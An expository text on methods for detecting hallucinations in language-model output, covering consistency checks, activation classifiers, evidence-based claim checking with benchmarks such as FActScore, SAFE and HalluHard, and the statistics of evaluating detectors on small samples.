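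The method is also harder to apply to long texts, because it needs a question that the model can answer repeatedly. One solution is to turn each claim into a question, but Bouchard and colleagues found that this often fails for small claims. For example, a language model might turn "Katherine Ryan was an actor" into "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so the answers can differ and all be true. The best scorers that used such questions had AUROCs of only about 0.56 to 0.65.

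Obeso and colleagues instead cut the text off just before a name or date and let the model continue it ten times. That avoids writing a question, but the continuations may still differ for harmless reasons. For example, the name of a school or a town could reasonably follow "She later taught at".

### Activation classifiers

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. An activation classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns in these numbers tend to accompany hallucinations. It can score text while the model is still generating it, and the model doesn't have to produce extra answers for comparison.

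Obeso and colleagues trained such classifiers to find hallucinated entities in long responses. Their prompts asked for many specific details, including biographies, citations and the background of court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, picked out the entities in each response and labelled them as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. These labels are sometimes wrong. The last two both counted as hallucinated, so the classifiers learned to detect a lack of support.

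For each token *i*, the classifier takes the hidden state **h**ᵢ from a layer about 95% of the way through the model and computes a score between 0 and 1:

*p*ᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*)

The risk score is calculated by multiplying each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adding the results and a constant *b*, and using the function σ to convert the total to a value between 0 and 1. The language model doesn't change.

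An entity's risk score is the highest score among its tokens. If "Halvard Medal" consists of three tokens that score 0.2, 0.85 and 0.4, the entity scores 0.85, while the average would be 0.48. Using the highest score makes sense because an error may affect only a single token. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong.

The training reflects this rule. The classifier first learns to give a high score to every token in a hallucinated entity. The emphasis then gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token in each entity, so a hallucinated entity needs only one high-scoring token, while every token in a supported entity has to score low.

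A second version adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights, to the layers below the classifier. They change the hidden states to make hallucinations easier to detect, but they can also change the model's output. With Llama-3.1-8B, adding a penalty for changes to the output kept it close to the original and the AUROC at 0.89.

For Llama-3.3-70B, both classifiers did much better than uncertainty-based methods on long responses. The table gives recall at a false-alarm rate of 10%. None of the classifiers had trained on the medical prompts.

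| Detector | General prompts: AUROC | General prompts: recall | Medical prompts: AUROC | Medical prompts: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 24% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 26% |
| Linear classifier | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Classifier with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 71% |

Even the best of these detectors makes many mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 100 entities in a response are hallucinated. With 72% recall and a 10% false alarm rate, the detector would catch about 14 of the 20 and wrongly flag 8 of the other 80, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

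The advantage is smaller for short answers. On TriviaQA, the linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.84 for token entropy. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy was slightly better, at 0.94 against 0.92. Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none, which left out the hardest cases to classify.

Short answers are much easier to label than long texts, but in tests with Llama-3.1-8B, linear classifiers trained on short answers had AUROCs about 0.10 lower on long responses than those trained on long responses. Training on more short answers didn't close the gap. Classifiers trained on long responses lost less than 0.05 when tested on short answers. A high score on trivia questions is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on biographies or legal summaries.

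The classifiers transferred better between models. When a classifier attached to one model scored responses written by another, its AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on its own model's responses. The classifier must therefore detect something about how a model represents a doubtful statement when processing it as input, and not only signs of uncertainty while the model generates text. The classifiers also worked on mathematics problems, although their training had covered only entities. Those for Llama-3.3-70B detected wrong solutions with AUROCs of about 0.87.

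Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to make a model stop and decline to answer when any token scored above a threshold. Without this monitoring, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80% of the questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. Lowering the threshold made the remaining answers more accurate, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also meant losing about half of the correct answers.

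Focusing on entities can also miss false relationships between real ones. For example, a text may give the wrong year for when a real scientist joined a real academy. The labelling process sometimes marked a whole phrase in such cases, so the classifiers had some training on false relationships, but they were mainly built to detect made-up or misused names, dates and citations.

### Scoring claims or sentences

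Bouchard and colleagues tested whether it is better to score claims or sentences. They used five models and two sets of prompts, one asking for biographies and the other for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, they generated an original response and ten more to compare it with. A language model then checked the original's claims and sentences against Wikipedia.

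Across the ten combinations of model and prompt set, the best claim-level scorer had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.80. The best sentence-level scorer ranged from about 0.57 to 0.716, with the highest result for biographies written by Llama 4. Sentences are harder to score because one sentence often contains several claims. If a sentence about Varnholm gives the right profession and the wrong birthplace, other answers will support part of it and contradict the rest.

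Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims, which can't be checked against a source, but kept sentences that contained them. Some of the difference between the claim and sentence results may therefore come from noisier sentence labels.

A simple method gave good results at the claim level. It averages the probability that each of the other responses supports the claim, and it was the best method or within 0.01 AUROC of the best in all ten cases. The main alternatives take much more computation because they extract claims from every response and build a network of which responses support which claims. For methods that compare the original response directly with the others, using more than five extra responses barely improved the results.

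The scores were much worse as probabilities. At the claim level, the expected calibration error was rarely below 0.1, and three of the network methods consistently had errors above 0.6. Sentence-level scores were generally even less well calibrated.

Badly calibrated scores can still be useful for filtering. About 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were correct, and deleting the half with the lowest confidence raised this to about 90%. At these rates, filtering 100 claims would delete about 23 of the 28 false claims, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones.

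### Rankings across tasks and models

Most studies test detectors on a few datasets and models, so their rankings may not hold elsewhere. OpenHalDet, published in June 2026, was designed to test this. It covers 17 datasets, including trivia, summaries, mathematics, programming and tool use, and runs all 16 detectors on four main models, two Llama and two Qwen3. It scores whole answers, which GPT-4o-mini labels by comparing them with reference answers.

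No method was best everywhere. The table shows AUROCs for six detectors on Llama-3.2-3B. MIND is an activation classifier.

| Detector | Question answering | Summaries | Mathematics | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
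| Semantic entropy | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Self-evaluation is the best of the six at finding faulty code but nearly useless on the multilingual questions, where perplexity does best. The performance of SelfCheckGPT's NLI version also varies by task. On Qwen3-8B, its AUROC was 0.836 on TriviaQA but 0.508 on MBPP, a set of programming problems, probably because correct programs can look very different from each other and NLI models learn to compare ordinary sentences. Performance also depends on the model being checked, since the same detector reached 0.72 on MBPP with the larger Qwen3-14B.

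More access to a model's internals didn't guarantee better results. MIND and CCS both use hidden states, but on Llama-3.2-3B, MIND had an average AUROC of 0.75, while CCS had 0.57, which was slightly worse than asking the model for its confidence.

Some of these differences are probably noise. The HumanEval programming test had only 33 usable answers for Llama-3.2-3B, so the 95% confidence interval for SelfCheckGPT's NLI version is wide, from 0.31 to 0.76. Self-evaluation still did better than chance on this test, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.97.

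Two features of the benchmark make some detectors look better than they would be in use. Li and colleagues trained classifiers such as MIND on part of each dataset and tested them on another part, so the results show how well these classifiers work on familiar kinds of questions. The benchmark also uses the test labels to decide whether a high or a low score should count as risky, so a detector that ranked answers slightly backwards would get an AUROC slightly above 0.5. Someone using a detector on unlabelled answers couldn't make this correction, so a result like 0.508 is no evidence that the detector works.

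### Errors that a model repeats

The main objection to consistency checks is that they miss errors the model repeats consistently. If Varnholm's wrong birthplace is a mistake copied from an old obituary, the model may output Luleå ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy is then 0, no answer contradicts another, and the token probability is high, as with a well-known fact.

OpenHalDet gives some indirect evidence that this matters. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, which a model is likely to have learned from its training text. On Llama-3.2-3B, all four detectors in the table had a lower AUROC on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, but the drop was much larger for the uncertainty-based methods than for the activation classifier.

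| Detector | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MIND | 0.86 | 0.75 |

Detectors that use a model's internal states may catch confident errors without outside evidence, because the model might represent a popular myth differently from a fact even if it states both with equal confidence. The TruthfulQA results fit this idea, and so does Phillips and colleagues' finding that adding an activation classifier to uncertainty scores brought error rates closer to their targets. But MIND was trained on other TruthfulQA questions and may have learned what questions about myths look like. The test also had only 154 answers. MIND's confidence interval (0.67 to 0.82) lies above perplexity's (0.46 to 0.64) but overlaps with SelfCheckGPT's (0.57 to 0.76).

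*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tests more broadly how well a model's internal states indicate whether a claim is true. Each detector takes a single claim, which may come from a person or any model, and scores it without a search engine or the original question. For example, a detector might give "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" a truth score of 0.98. Methods that compare repeated answers to a question can't be used here, because the detector isn't given the question.

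Their own detector, INTRA, combines evidence from several layers:

1. In each layer, it computes a weighted average of the claim's hidden states, with learned weights that give more influence to informative tokens.
2. A linear classifier turns each layer's average into a probability that the claim is true.
3. A normalisation step puts the probabilities from different layers on a common scale.
4. A regression model combines the results from the middle third of the layers into one score.

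In symbols, where *q* is the normalisation, *p*ₗ is the probability from layer *l*, and βₗ and *b* are learned:

truth score = sum over middle layers of βₗ × *q*(*p*ₗ) + *b*

The regression uses different training examples from the layer classifiers, so it doesn't give a classifier more weight merely because that classifier memorised its training data. The layer classifiers are deliberately simple because earlier methods often did worse on data unlike their training data.

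Vazhentsev and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine datasets with three models. The datasets covered obscure facts, claims in many languages, claims written by people and claims taken from long generated texts. Methods that use the model's internal states often beat those based on output probabilities, and INTRA had the best average performance.

These results support part of the reply. Internal states contain information about truth that output probabilities miss, even for claims that the model didn't write. But the comparison leaves out consistency checks, and none of its datasets isolates errors that a model makes every time. It therefore doesn't show how many of those errors an activation classifier would catch.

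Even with a better classifier, a detector that uses only the model is limited to what the model learned in training. A model trained on many texts debunking a myth may represent the myth as doubtful. But if the mistaken obituary was the only text about Varnholm in the training data, nothing in the model's internal states is likely to distinguish her false birthplace from a true one. Checking the encyclopedia entry would reveal the error. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe their approach as a complement to methods that look up evidence.

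## Risk scores from checking claims against evidence

A detector with a search engine can look for the encyclopedia entry itself. It extracts the claims from an answer, restores their context, searches for evidence, judges whether the evidence supports each claim, and combines the verdicts. A mistake at any step can make the detector misjudge whether a claim is true.

### One claim through the pipeline

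The second sentence of the answer about Varnholm was "She received the Halvard Medal in 1934 and later taught at a school in Piteå." A language model first splits this sentence into two claims, one about the medal and one about the school. The model could miss a claim or change its meaning. If the answer had said that Varnholm "may have received" the medal and the model dropped "may", it would create a claim the chatbot never made.

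Current models seem to be good at extracting claims. HalluHard, a benchmark from February 2026, compared its automated extractor with two people who extracted claims from the same ten responses. The extractor found all 120 claims that both people found, plus seven valid ones that at least one of them missed. It also extracted one claim that it shouldn't have.

A detector will have a hard time searching for evidence about the claim "She received the Halvard Medal in 1934" until it replaces "She". It might rewrite the claim as "Tilda Varnholm, a Swedish cartographer, received the Halvard Medal in 1934". Without "a Swedish cartographer", the search could find a different Tilda Varnholm. Some claims need more context than a rewrite can supply. For example, when a chatbot writes a program that defines a function and then uses it, a web search for that function finds nothing, so the detector may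 wrongly flag the function as nonexistent.

The detector then searches for the medal and finds nothing. That could mean that the medal never existed, or that the records are on paper in an archive, like the staff register that lists Varnholm's teaching post. A search can also return inaccurate evidence, such as an obituary with the wrong birthplace.

A detector can miss evidence that is available online if it doesn't read the full source. One claim in the HalluHard tests, with a review article cited as support, was that leptoquarks, a type of hypothetical particle, can contribute to a rare particle decay. SAFE, a checker from 2024, rejected the claim because its search snippets didn't mention this. HalluHard's own checker used the full text and found that the review discusses the contribution.

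Next, a language model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The result depends on how strict the model is. HalluHard's judge rejected a citation of a physics article because the response gave the pages as 637–644 and the publisher listed 637–645, but a human annotator accepted it. Another response cited Carol Dweck's work on growth mindset for the advice to ask struggling physics students questions such as "What principle applies here?" The judge rejected the claim because these questions aren't in Dweck's book, while another automated checker accepted them as examples of her advice. The human annotators disagreed with each other about similar cases because one wanted the source to use the claim's own terms and the other accepted a paraphrase.

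A detector can turn the verdict on a single claim into a risk score of 0 or 1, or it can use the judge's probability that the claim is unsupported. For a whole answer, the usual summary is the share of claims that the evidence supports, which can hide a serious error. For example, a legal memo with 19 supported claims and one made-up court case is 95% supported, but the made-up case may still get a lawyer into trouble.

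### FActScore and SAFE

Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced an influential version of this method in *FActScore* (2023). They split a model's answer into claims, which they call atomic facts, and compute:

FActScore = atomic facts that the knowledge source supports / all atomic facts

A model's FActScore is the average score of its answers. The score depends on the chosen knowledge source. The answer about Varnholm scores 25% against the encyclopedia entry, but would score 50% against a source that also included the staff register.

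*OpenFActScore* (2025) states the method's three assumptions. Whether the source supports a fact must be beyond debate, all facts must matter equally, and the pieces of information in the source must not conflict or overlap. The claim about Dweck violates the first assumption, and the made-up court case violates the second. A source containing both the encyclopedia entry and the mistaken obituary would violate the third.

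FActScore also rewards a model for writing less. An answer that consists only of "She was a cartographer" scores 100%. Wei, Yang and colleagues addressed this problem in 2024, when they introduced SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) along with a set of prompts called LongFact. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE uses GPT-3.5-turbo as its language model and Google for its searches. The final score, F1@K, combines the share of facts that are supported (precision) with a measure of how much the answer covers (recall). These words have different meanings here than they do for a detector's flags. K is the number of facts that a reader would like to see:

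recall = supported facts / K, with a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a reader wants four facts about Varnholm, the one-claim answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1@4 is 0.4. In the LongFact results, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5%, compared with 95.0% for GPT-4 Turbo. Raising K from 64 to 178 lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score to 66.4%. Recall counts all supported facts equally, so an answer can reach the target number with trivial facts.

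Changing the evidence can change the verdicts too. To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) used SAFE's procedure with Wikipedia instead of Google. Its counts correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 for supported facts and 0.82 for unsupported facts, and the researchers concluded that the change had very little impact. But two checkers can report similar counts without flagging the same claims, and long answers tend to contain more supported facts whichever source the checker uses, which can raise the correlation. The verdicts would probably also differ more for claims about people who don't have Wikipedia pages.

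A live search is useful for testing whether an answer is correct today. *HalluLens* defines an extrinsic hallucination as an answer that deviates from the model's training data, and recommends testing for it with a fixed set of documents instead.

### HalluHard

SAFE checks facts whether or not the answer cites a source for them. HalluHard requires models to cite their sources and then checks both the citations and the claims. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*, HalluHard's creators wanted a harder test because models were already close to the maximum score on older ones. For example, GPT-5 Thinking with web search gets 95.1% on SimpleQA, and an estimated 3% of that benchmark's items are wrong.

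HalluHard has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. After each answer, another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns. For law, research and medicine, the checker takes five claims from each response, searches the web and opens full documents, including PDFs. It then makes two separate checks:

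1. The source must exist and match the citation. For a legal case, this includes the names of the parties, the year and the page numbers, if the response gives them.
2. The source must fully support the claim. If it supports only part of the claim, the claim fails.

A claim with a failed citation automatically fails the second check. If the model responds that it can't verify something, the checker records an abstention and no hallucination. It also records no hallucination if a technical problem, such as a blocked or missing page, prevents the check. This avoids penalising a model for a website's restrictions, but the checker could miss a made-up web address, because that would also lead to a missing page.

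The judge scores each programming response as a whole because functions often make sense only in context. It counts a response as hallucinated if it finds a nonexistent package, a wrong installation instruction or an incorrect use of a function. The averages in this table therefore combine a rate per claim for the other three subjects with a rate per response for programming.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
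|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average of the 17 configurations. Web search helped both Claude and GPT-5.2 a lot in research and medicine, but it didn't help Claude with programming or GPT-5.2 with law. All the models in the test came out between August and December 2025, so these rates may not apply to newer ones.

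For the research questions, HalluHard also reports citation failures and content failures separately. With web search, Claude's citation failure rate fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and its content failure rate fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. Because a failed citation also counts as a content failure, subtracting the citation failure rate from the content failure rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

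| Model, research questions | Citation fails | Real source, but no support | All content failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.3% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 45.7% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 6.4% | 45.2% | 51.6% |

Web search halved this share for Claude but left it almost unchanged for GPT-5.2, which improved mostly by citing sources that exist more often. One likely reason is that GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopedias. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the checker could open these but the models couldn't open them from their search results. GPT-5.2 may therefore have cited papers after seeing little more than a title and a summary.

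In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose over the course of a conversation. For the seven models the creators examined on research questions, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later. Their explanation is that a model sees the whole conversation and builds on its earlier mistakes. Hallucination rates fell in programming, where conversations tended to move from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function.

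More reasoning didn't reliably lower the hallucination rate. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% without reasoning, 29% with low effort, 34% with medium and 26% with high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at all three effort settings. Both models made more claims per answer when they reasoned more. Since the checker takes at most five claims from each response, a longer answer can contain more false claims without having a higher hallucination rate.

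HalluHard also includes an experiment with 350 short questions, some about real but obscure things and others about invented ones, such as the elevation of "Mount Everbriar". On art and research, which allowed a direct comparison, models declined more often when the artwork or paper was made up and hallucinated more often when it was real but obscure. The suggested explanation is that obscure things leave enough traces in the training data to encourage a guess but too few to make it correct. A test that uses only made-up names could therefore underestimate how often a model invents details about real but little-known people.

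### The cost of checking

Checking claims takes much more work than reading a model's token probabilities. For an answer with 20 claims, a checker that runs three searches per claim and opens two pages per search has to run 60 searches and read 120 pages.

To limit costs, HalluHard used only 100 opening questions each for law, research and medicine. With three turns and five claims per response, that still meant checking up to 1,500 claims per subject, or 4,500 for each model configuration. Using all 750 opening questions in these subjects would have raised the maximum to 11,250. Human checking is even harder to scale. Min and colleagues developed an automated version of FActScore because the original, which relied on people to check claims, was slow and expensive.

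Several claims often cite the same document, so a checker can easily save work by downloading it once and reusing it. It can also use a smaller model or a cheaper source, as in *FactAlign*, but then it may miss evidence. Checking only some of the claims also saves work, but requires a way to choose them.

### Scores from surface features

One way to choose that takes very little work is to look for warning signs in the text, such as missing citations or biographical content. LongtermWiki, an online reference site, has a dashboard that uses this type of hallucination risk score. It covers 778 pages and puts 122 of them, or about 16%, in a "high risk" category.

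Surface features can be informative. Biographies of little-known people, for example, are full of the rare facts that models tend to make up. The subject of a claim can also help. On HalluHard, without web search, 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's research claims and 45% of its legal claims are hallucinated. Suppose someone takes equal numbers of each and, without reading them, gives every research claim a risk score of 1 and every legal claim a score of 0. About 65% of the hallucinated claims then get a score of 1, and about 78% of the others get a score of 0. For a score with only two values, the AUROC is the average of these two shares, about 0.71.

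With web search, the hallucination rates are 30% for research and 33% for law, and the same score's AUROC falls to 0.48, which is no better than chance. A surface feature that predicts errors in a model's text may therefore stop working when the model gets a new tool.

Citations have a similar problem. All the claims that HalluHard checked in law, research and medicine came with citations, so a score based on missing citations would be the same for every claim, giving an AUROC of 0.5. Confirming that the cited source exists wouldn't help much either. In the research questions, about three quarters of the failures by Claude with web search and nearly nine in ten of those by GPT-5.2 cited a real source. A writer could also lower a page's risk score by adding irrelevant citations, which would make the page worse.

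LongtermWiki's dashboard doesn't report how well its scores match the results of checking claims. The 122 pages labeled "high risk" are candidates for checking, but the label doesn't show how many contain a hallucination. Measuring the scores' accuracy would require checking claims from the other 656 pages too. For example, if 30% of the "high risk" pages and 10% of the others contained a fabricated claim, a "high risk" page would be three times as likely to contain one. But an editor who checked only the "high risk" pages would find about 37 pages with fabrications and miss about 66.

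### Predictions and verdicts

A risk score based on surface features, repeated answers or internal states predicts what a check would find. Checking a claim against evidence produces a verdict and a source that a reader can inspect. If an editor has time to check four of the ten claims in the earlier example, they would choose the four with the highest risk scores, which are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65. The editor finds that the first three are fabricated and the fourth is true, so the fourth claim's score of 0.65 no longer matters. The other six claims, two of which are fabricated, still have only predictions.

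The editor checked only the four claims with the highest scores, so the result is a poor guide to the whole set. Three of those four were fabricated, compared with five of all ten. To estimate the overall rate, the editor would also have to check a random sample, including some claims with low scores.

An automated verdict can also be wrong. A person who reviewed 100 of HalluHard's verdicts on legal claims disagreed with 14% of the verdicts about whether the source supported the claim. A useful report therefore includes the passage the checker relied on and lists contradicted claims separately from those that were unverifiable or whose source was unavailable.

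## What a handful of probes can and cannot show

In the ten-claim example, the detector judged eight claims correctly at a threshold of 0.5 and had an AUROC of 0.88. It is tempting to conclude that the detector works, but there is a short argument against doing so:

1. A verdict on a detector is about claims that nobody has checked yet.
2. The claims from the probes are a sample of those claims.
3. A small sample is compatible with very different true values.

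If all three premises hold, ten claims can't show whether a detector is mediocre or excellent. But each premise has exceptions, and a handful of probes is most useful in some of those.

### From ten claims to all the others

The first premise fails if the ten claims are the only ones that matter. An editor who has checked every claim in an article knows how many were made up and needs no statistics. But saying "this detector works" is a prediction about the next article. Nicholls (2014), in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1*, argues that a number without an estimate of its uncertainty is only a report of what somebody did. His example is a flood in Grand Forks, North Dakota. In early 1997, the US National Weather Service predicted that the Red River would rise to 49 feet, and the town set its levees at 51 feet. The margin of error was nine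 feet either way, but the forecasters didn't publish it, partly because they feared criticism for being imprecise. The river reached 54 feet and caused $3.5 billion in damage.

The second premise is often false. Ten claims are a fair sample only if the evaluator draws them at random from the claims of interest. People who write ten probes by hand usually pick questions they expect the chatbot to get wrong, or the first ones that come to mind. An evaluator would learn little about how a detector performs on medical summaries from ten questions about invented medals, or even from a thousand. Error bars don't account for this bias. As Nicholls points out, they describe how much a result would vary if someone repeated the same procedure, and a biased procedure can give the same wrong answer each time.

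The calculations below assume that the ten claims are independent random draws, five from all fabricated claims and five from all supported ones. This assumption favors the evaluator, partly because claims from the same answer tend to resemble one another. Even with this advantage, the third premise holds for most questions about a detector's quality.

### Intervals for accuracy, recall and false alarms

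A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook formula for a share of *n* items relies on the normal distribution:

share ± 1.96 × √(share × (1 − share) / *n*)

For eight correct out of ten, the formula gives a range from 55% to 105%, even though accuracy cannot exceed 100%. It does even worse for ten out of ten, where it gives a margin of error of zero, as if the detector were certain never to make a mistake. But a detector with a true accuracy of 80% gets ten out of ten about 11% of the time.

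Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such formulas on simulated data. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula for large samples.) They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each one, they simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each method's interval contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the normal formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results thousands of times, also missed too often.

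Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives, which were close to the target at every size. One is the Wilson interval. It includes every true rate *p* that satisfies:

|observed share − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error now depends on the possible true rate instead of the observed share. As a result, the interval can't extend beyond 0% or 100%, and it doesn't shrink to nothing after a perfect result. For ten out of ten, it runs from 72% to 100%. These are the intervals for the ten-claim example at a threshold of 0.5:

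| Measure | Observed | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claims judged correctly | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| Recall | 4 of 5 | 38% to 96% |
| False-alarm rate | 1 of 5 | 4% to 62% |

The first interval just includes 50%, the accuracy expected from tossing a coin for each claim. A coin would get at least eight of the ten right about 5% of the time. Given the interval for recall, the detector might miss most fabrications or almost none. Given the last interval, a company that ran the detector on 1,000 true claims could see anywhere from about 40 to about 620 of them blocked.

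The other recommended method is Bayesian. It starts by assuming that every accuracy between 0% and 100% is equally likely, then updates on the results. For eight out of ten, it gives an interval from 48% to 94%, almost the same as Wilson's. It also gives the probability that the detector's accuracy is above a chosen level. Under that starting assumption, the probability is about 97% for accuracy above 50%, 38% for accuracy above 80%, and 9% for accuracy above 90%. Someone who started with a different view, perhaps because similar detectors had done badly, would get different probabilities.

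These methods describe the uncertainty more accurately, but they don't remove it. The Wilson interval for eight out of ten is 45 percentage points wide, about as wide as the part of the normal interval that falls at or below 100%. Only more data would make it much narrower, and even then it narrows slowly, because the width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of claims. With 80 correct out of 100, the interval would still run from 71% to 87%.

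Some statisticians would not calculate any statistics from ten items. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated small evaluations and built evalstats, a software package that picks a suitable method for each dataset. It uses the Wilson interval for a single rate and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. The cutoff is partly a judgement call, but Arawjo found that limiting false positives while still detecting real differences was hardest at 15 items. He also advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items because they were too narrow in nearly every setting he tried.

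### The uncertainty of an AUROC

The AUROC of 0.88 comes from 22 correctly ordered pairs out of 25. Those pairs come from only ten claims, each of which appears in five pairs, so a change to one claim's score can affect several pairs at once. If the fabricated claim that scored 0.3 had scored 0.05 instead, all five of its pairs would have been ordered incorrectly and the AUROC would have dropped to 0.76. If it had scored 0.75, the AUROC would have been 0.96.

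There is a standard formula for the uncertainty, which Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. It needs only the AUROC, *A*, and the numbers of fabricated and supported claims, *n*₁ and *n*₀:

SE² = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] / (*n*₁ × *n*₀)

*Q*₁ = *A* / (2 − *A*)

*Q*₂ = 2*A*² / (1 + *A*)

SE is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. *Q*₁ estimates the chance that two random fabricated claims both outscore the same supported claim, and *Q*₂ estimates the chance that one fabricated claim outscores two supported ones. The formula includes them because pairs that share a claim tend to be ranked correctly or incorrectly together.

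For the ten claims, *Q*₁ is 0.786 and *Q*₂ is 0.824. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.106, 0.045 and 0.198, and sum to 0.349. Dividing by 25 gives 0.0139, whose square root, the standard error, is about 0.12. An interval of 1.96 standard errors around 0.88 runs from 0.65 to 1.11, again past the maximum. Nicholls recommends a larger multiplier for small samples. With five claims of each kind it is about 2.3, which lowers the bottom of the interval to 0.61.

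Other formulas give similar results. Nicholls presents a simpler version of Hanley and McNeil's formula, which gives a standard error of 0.11. A method by DeLong and colleagues gives the same value, using the actual scores instead of assuming a typical shape for the ROC curve. However, none of these formulas works for a perfect result. If all five fabricated claims outscored all five supported ones, each formula would give a standard error of zero.

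An interval from about 0.61 to 1 covers detectors of very different quality, including both token entropy (0.71) and the best activation classifier (0.90) in Obeso and colleagues' tests on long responses. The ten claims can't show which of the two the invented detector resembles.

Adding claims of only one kind reduces the standard error only slightly. Nicholls explains that the error has two sources, the limited numbers of positive and negative cases (in his field, molecules that do or don't have a desired effect). True claims are easy to collect, but adding a million of them to the five fabricated ones would lower the standard error only from 0.12 to about 0.10, by Hanley and McNeil's formula.

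The uncertainty is still considerable in much larger samples. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a medical study, used the formula to check whether 193 patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome were enough to evaluate a blood test. The researchers expected an AUROC of 0.75 and about 41 patients to improve rapidly. These figures gave a standard error of 0.047 and an interval from 0.66 to 0.84, which they considered narrow enough for their purpose.

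### Zero failures in ten

Suppose a detector raises no false alarms on ten supported claims. If its true false-alarm rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in *n* claims is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The largest rate that still gives at least a 5% chance of a clean result is:

*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For ten claims, this limit is 26%. A detector that wrongly flags a quarter of all true claims would still raise no false alarms in a test of ten about 6% of the time. The "rule of three" approximates the limit as 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It gives 30% for ten claims, which is slightly too high, and 3% for 100 claims, which is almost exact.

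At 0.68, the strictest threshold in the ten-claim example, the detector flagged three fabricated claims and no supported ones. But the example has only five supported claims, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 45%. Three correct flags out of three is also weak evidence of high precision, because a true precision of 37% would produce that result about 5% of the time.

### Comparing two detectors

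A comparison can be more informative than a single score, because two detectors can judge the same claims. If a claim is hard for both, its difficulty cancels out. Suppose the first detector gets eight of the ten claims right and a second gets three right, all of which the first also got right. The difference is 50 percentage points.

For an exact paired test, only the claims on which one detector is right and the other wrong matter. Here there are five, and the first detector wins all of them. If the two were equally good, each of these claims would be like a coin toss. The chance that either detector would win all five is:

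*p* = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 1/16 ≈ 0.06

A lead of five wins to none is not statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but six to none is, with a *p* of 0.03. Arawjo recommends a less strict version of the test, McNemar's mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives a *p* of 0.03 for five wins to none, so whether that result is significant depends on which of these two reasonable tests the evaluator uses.

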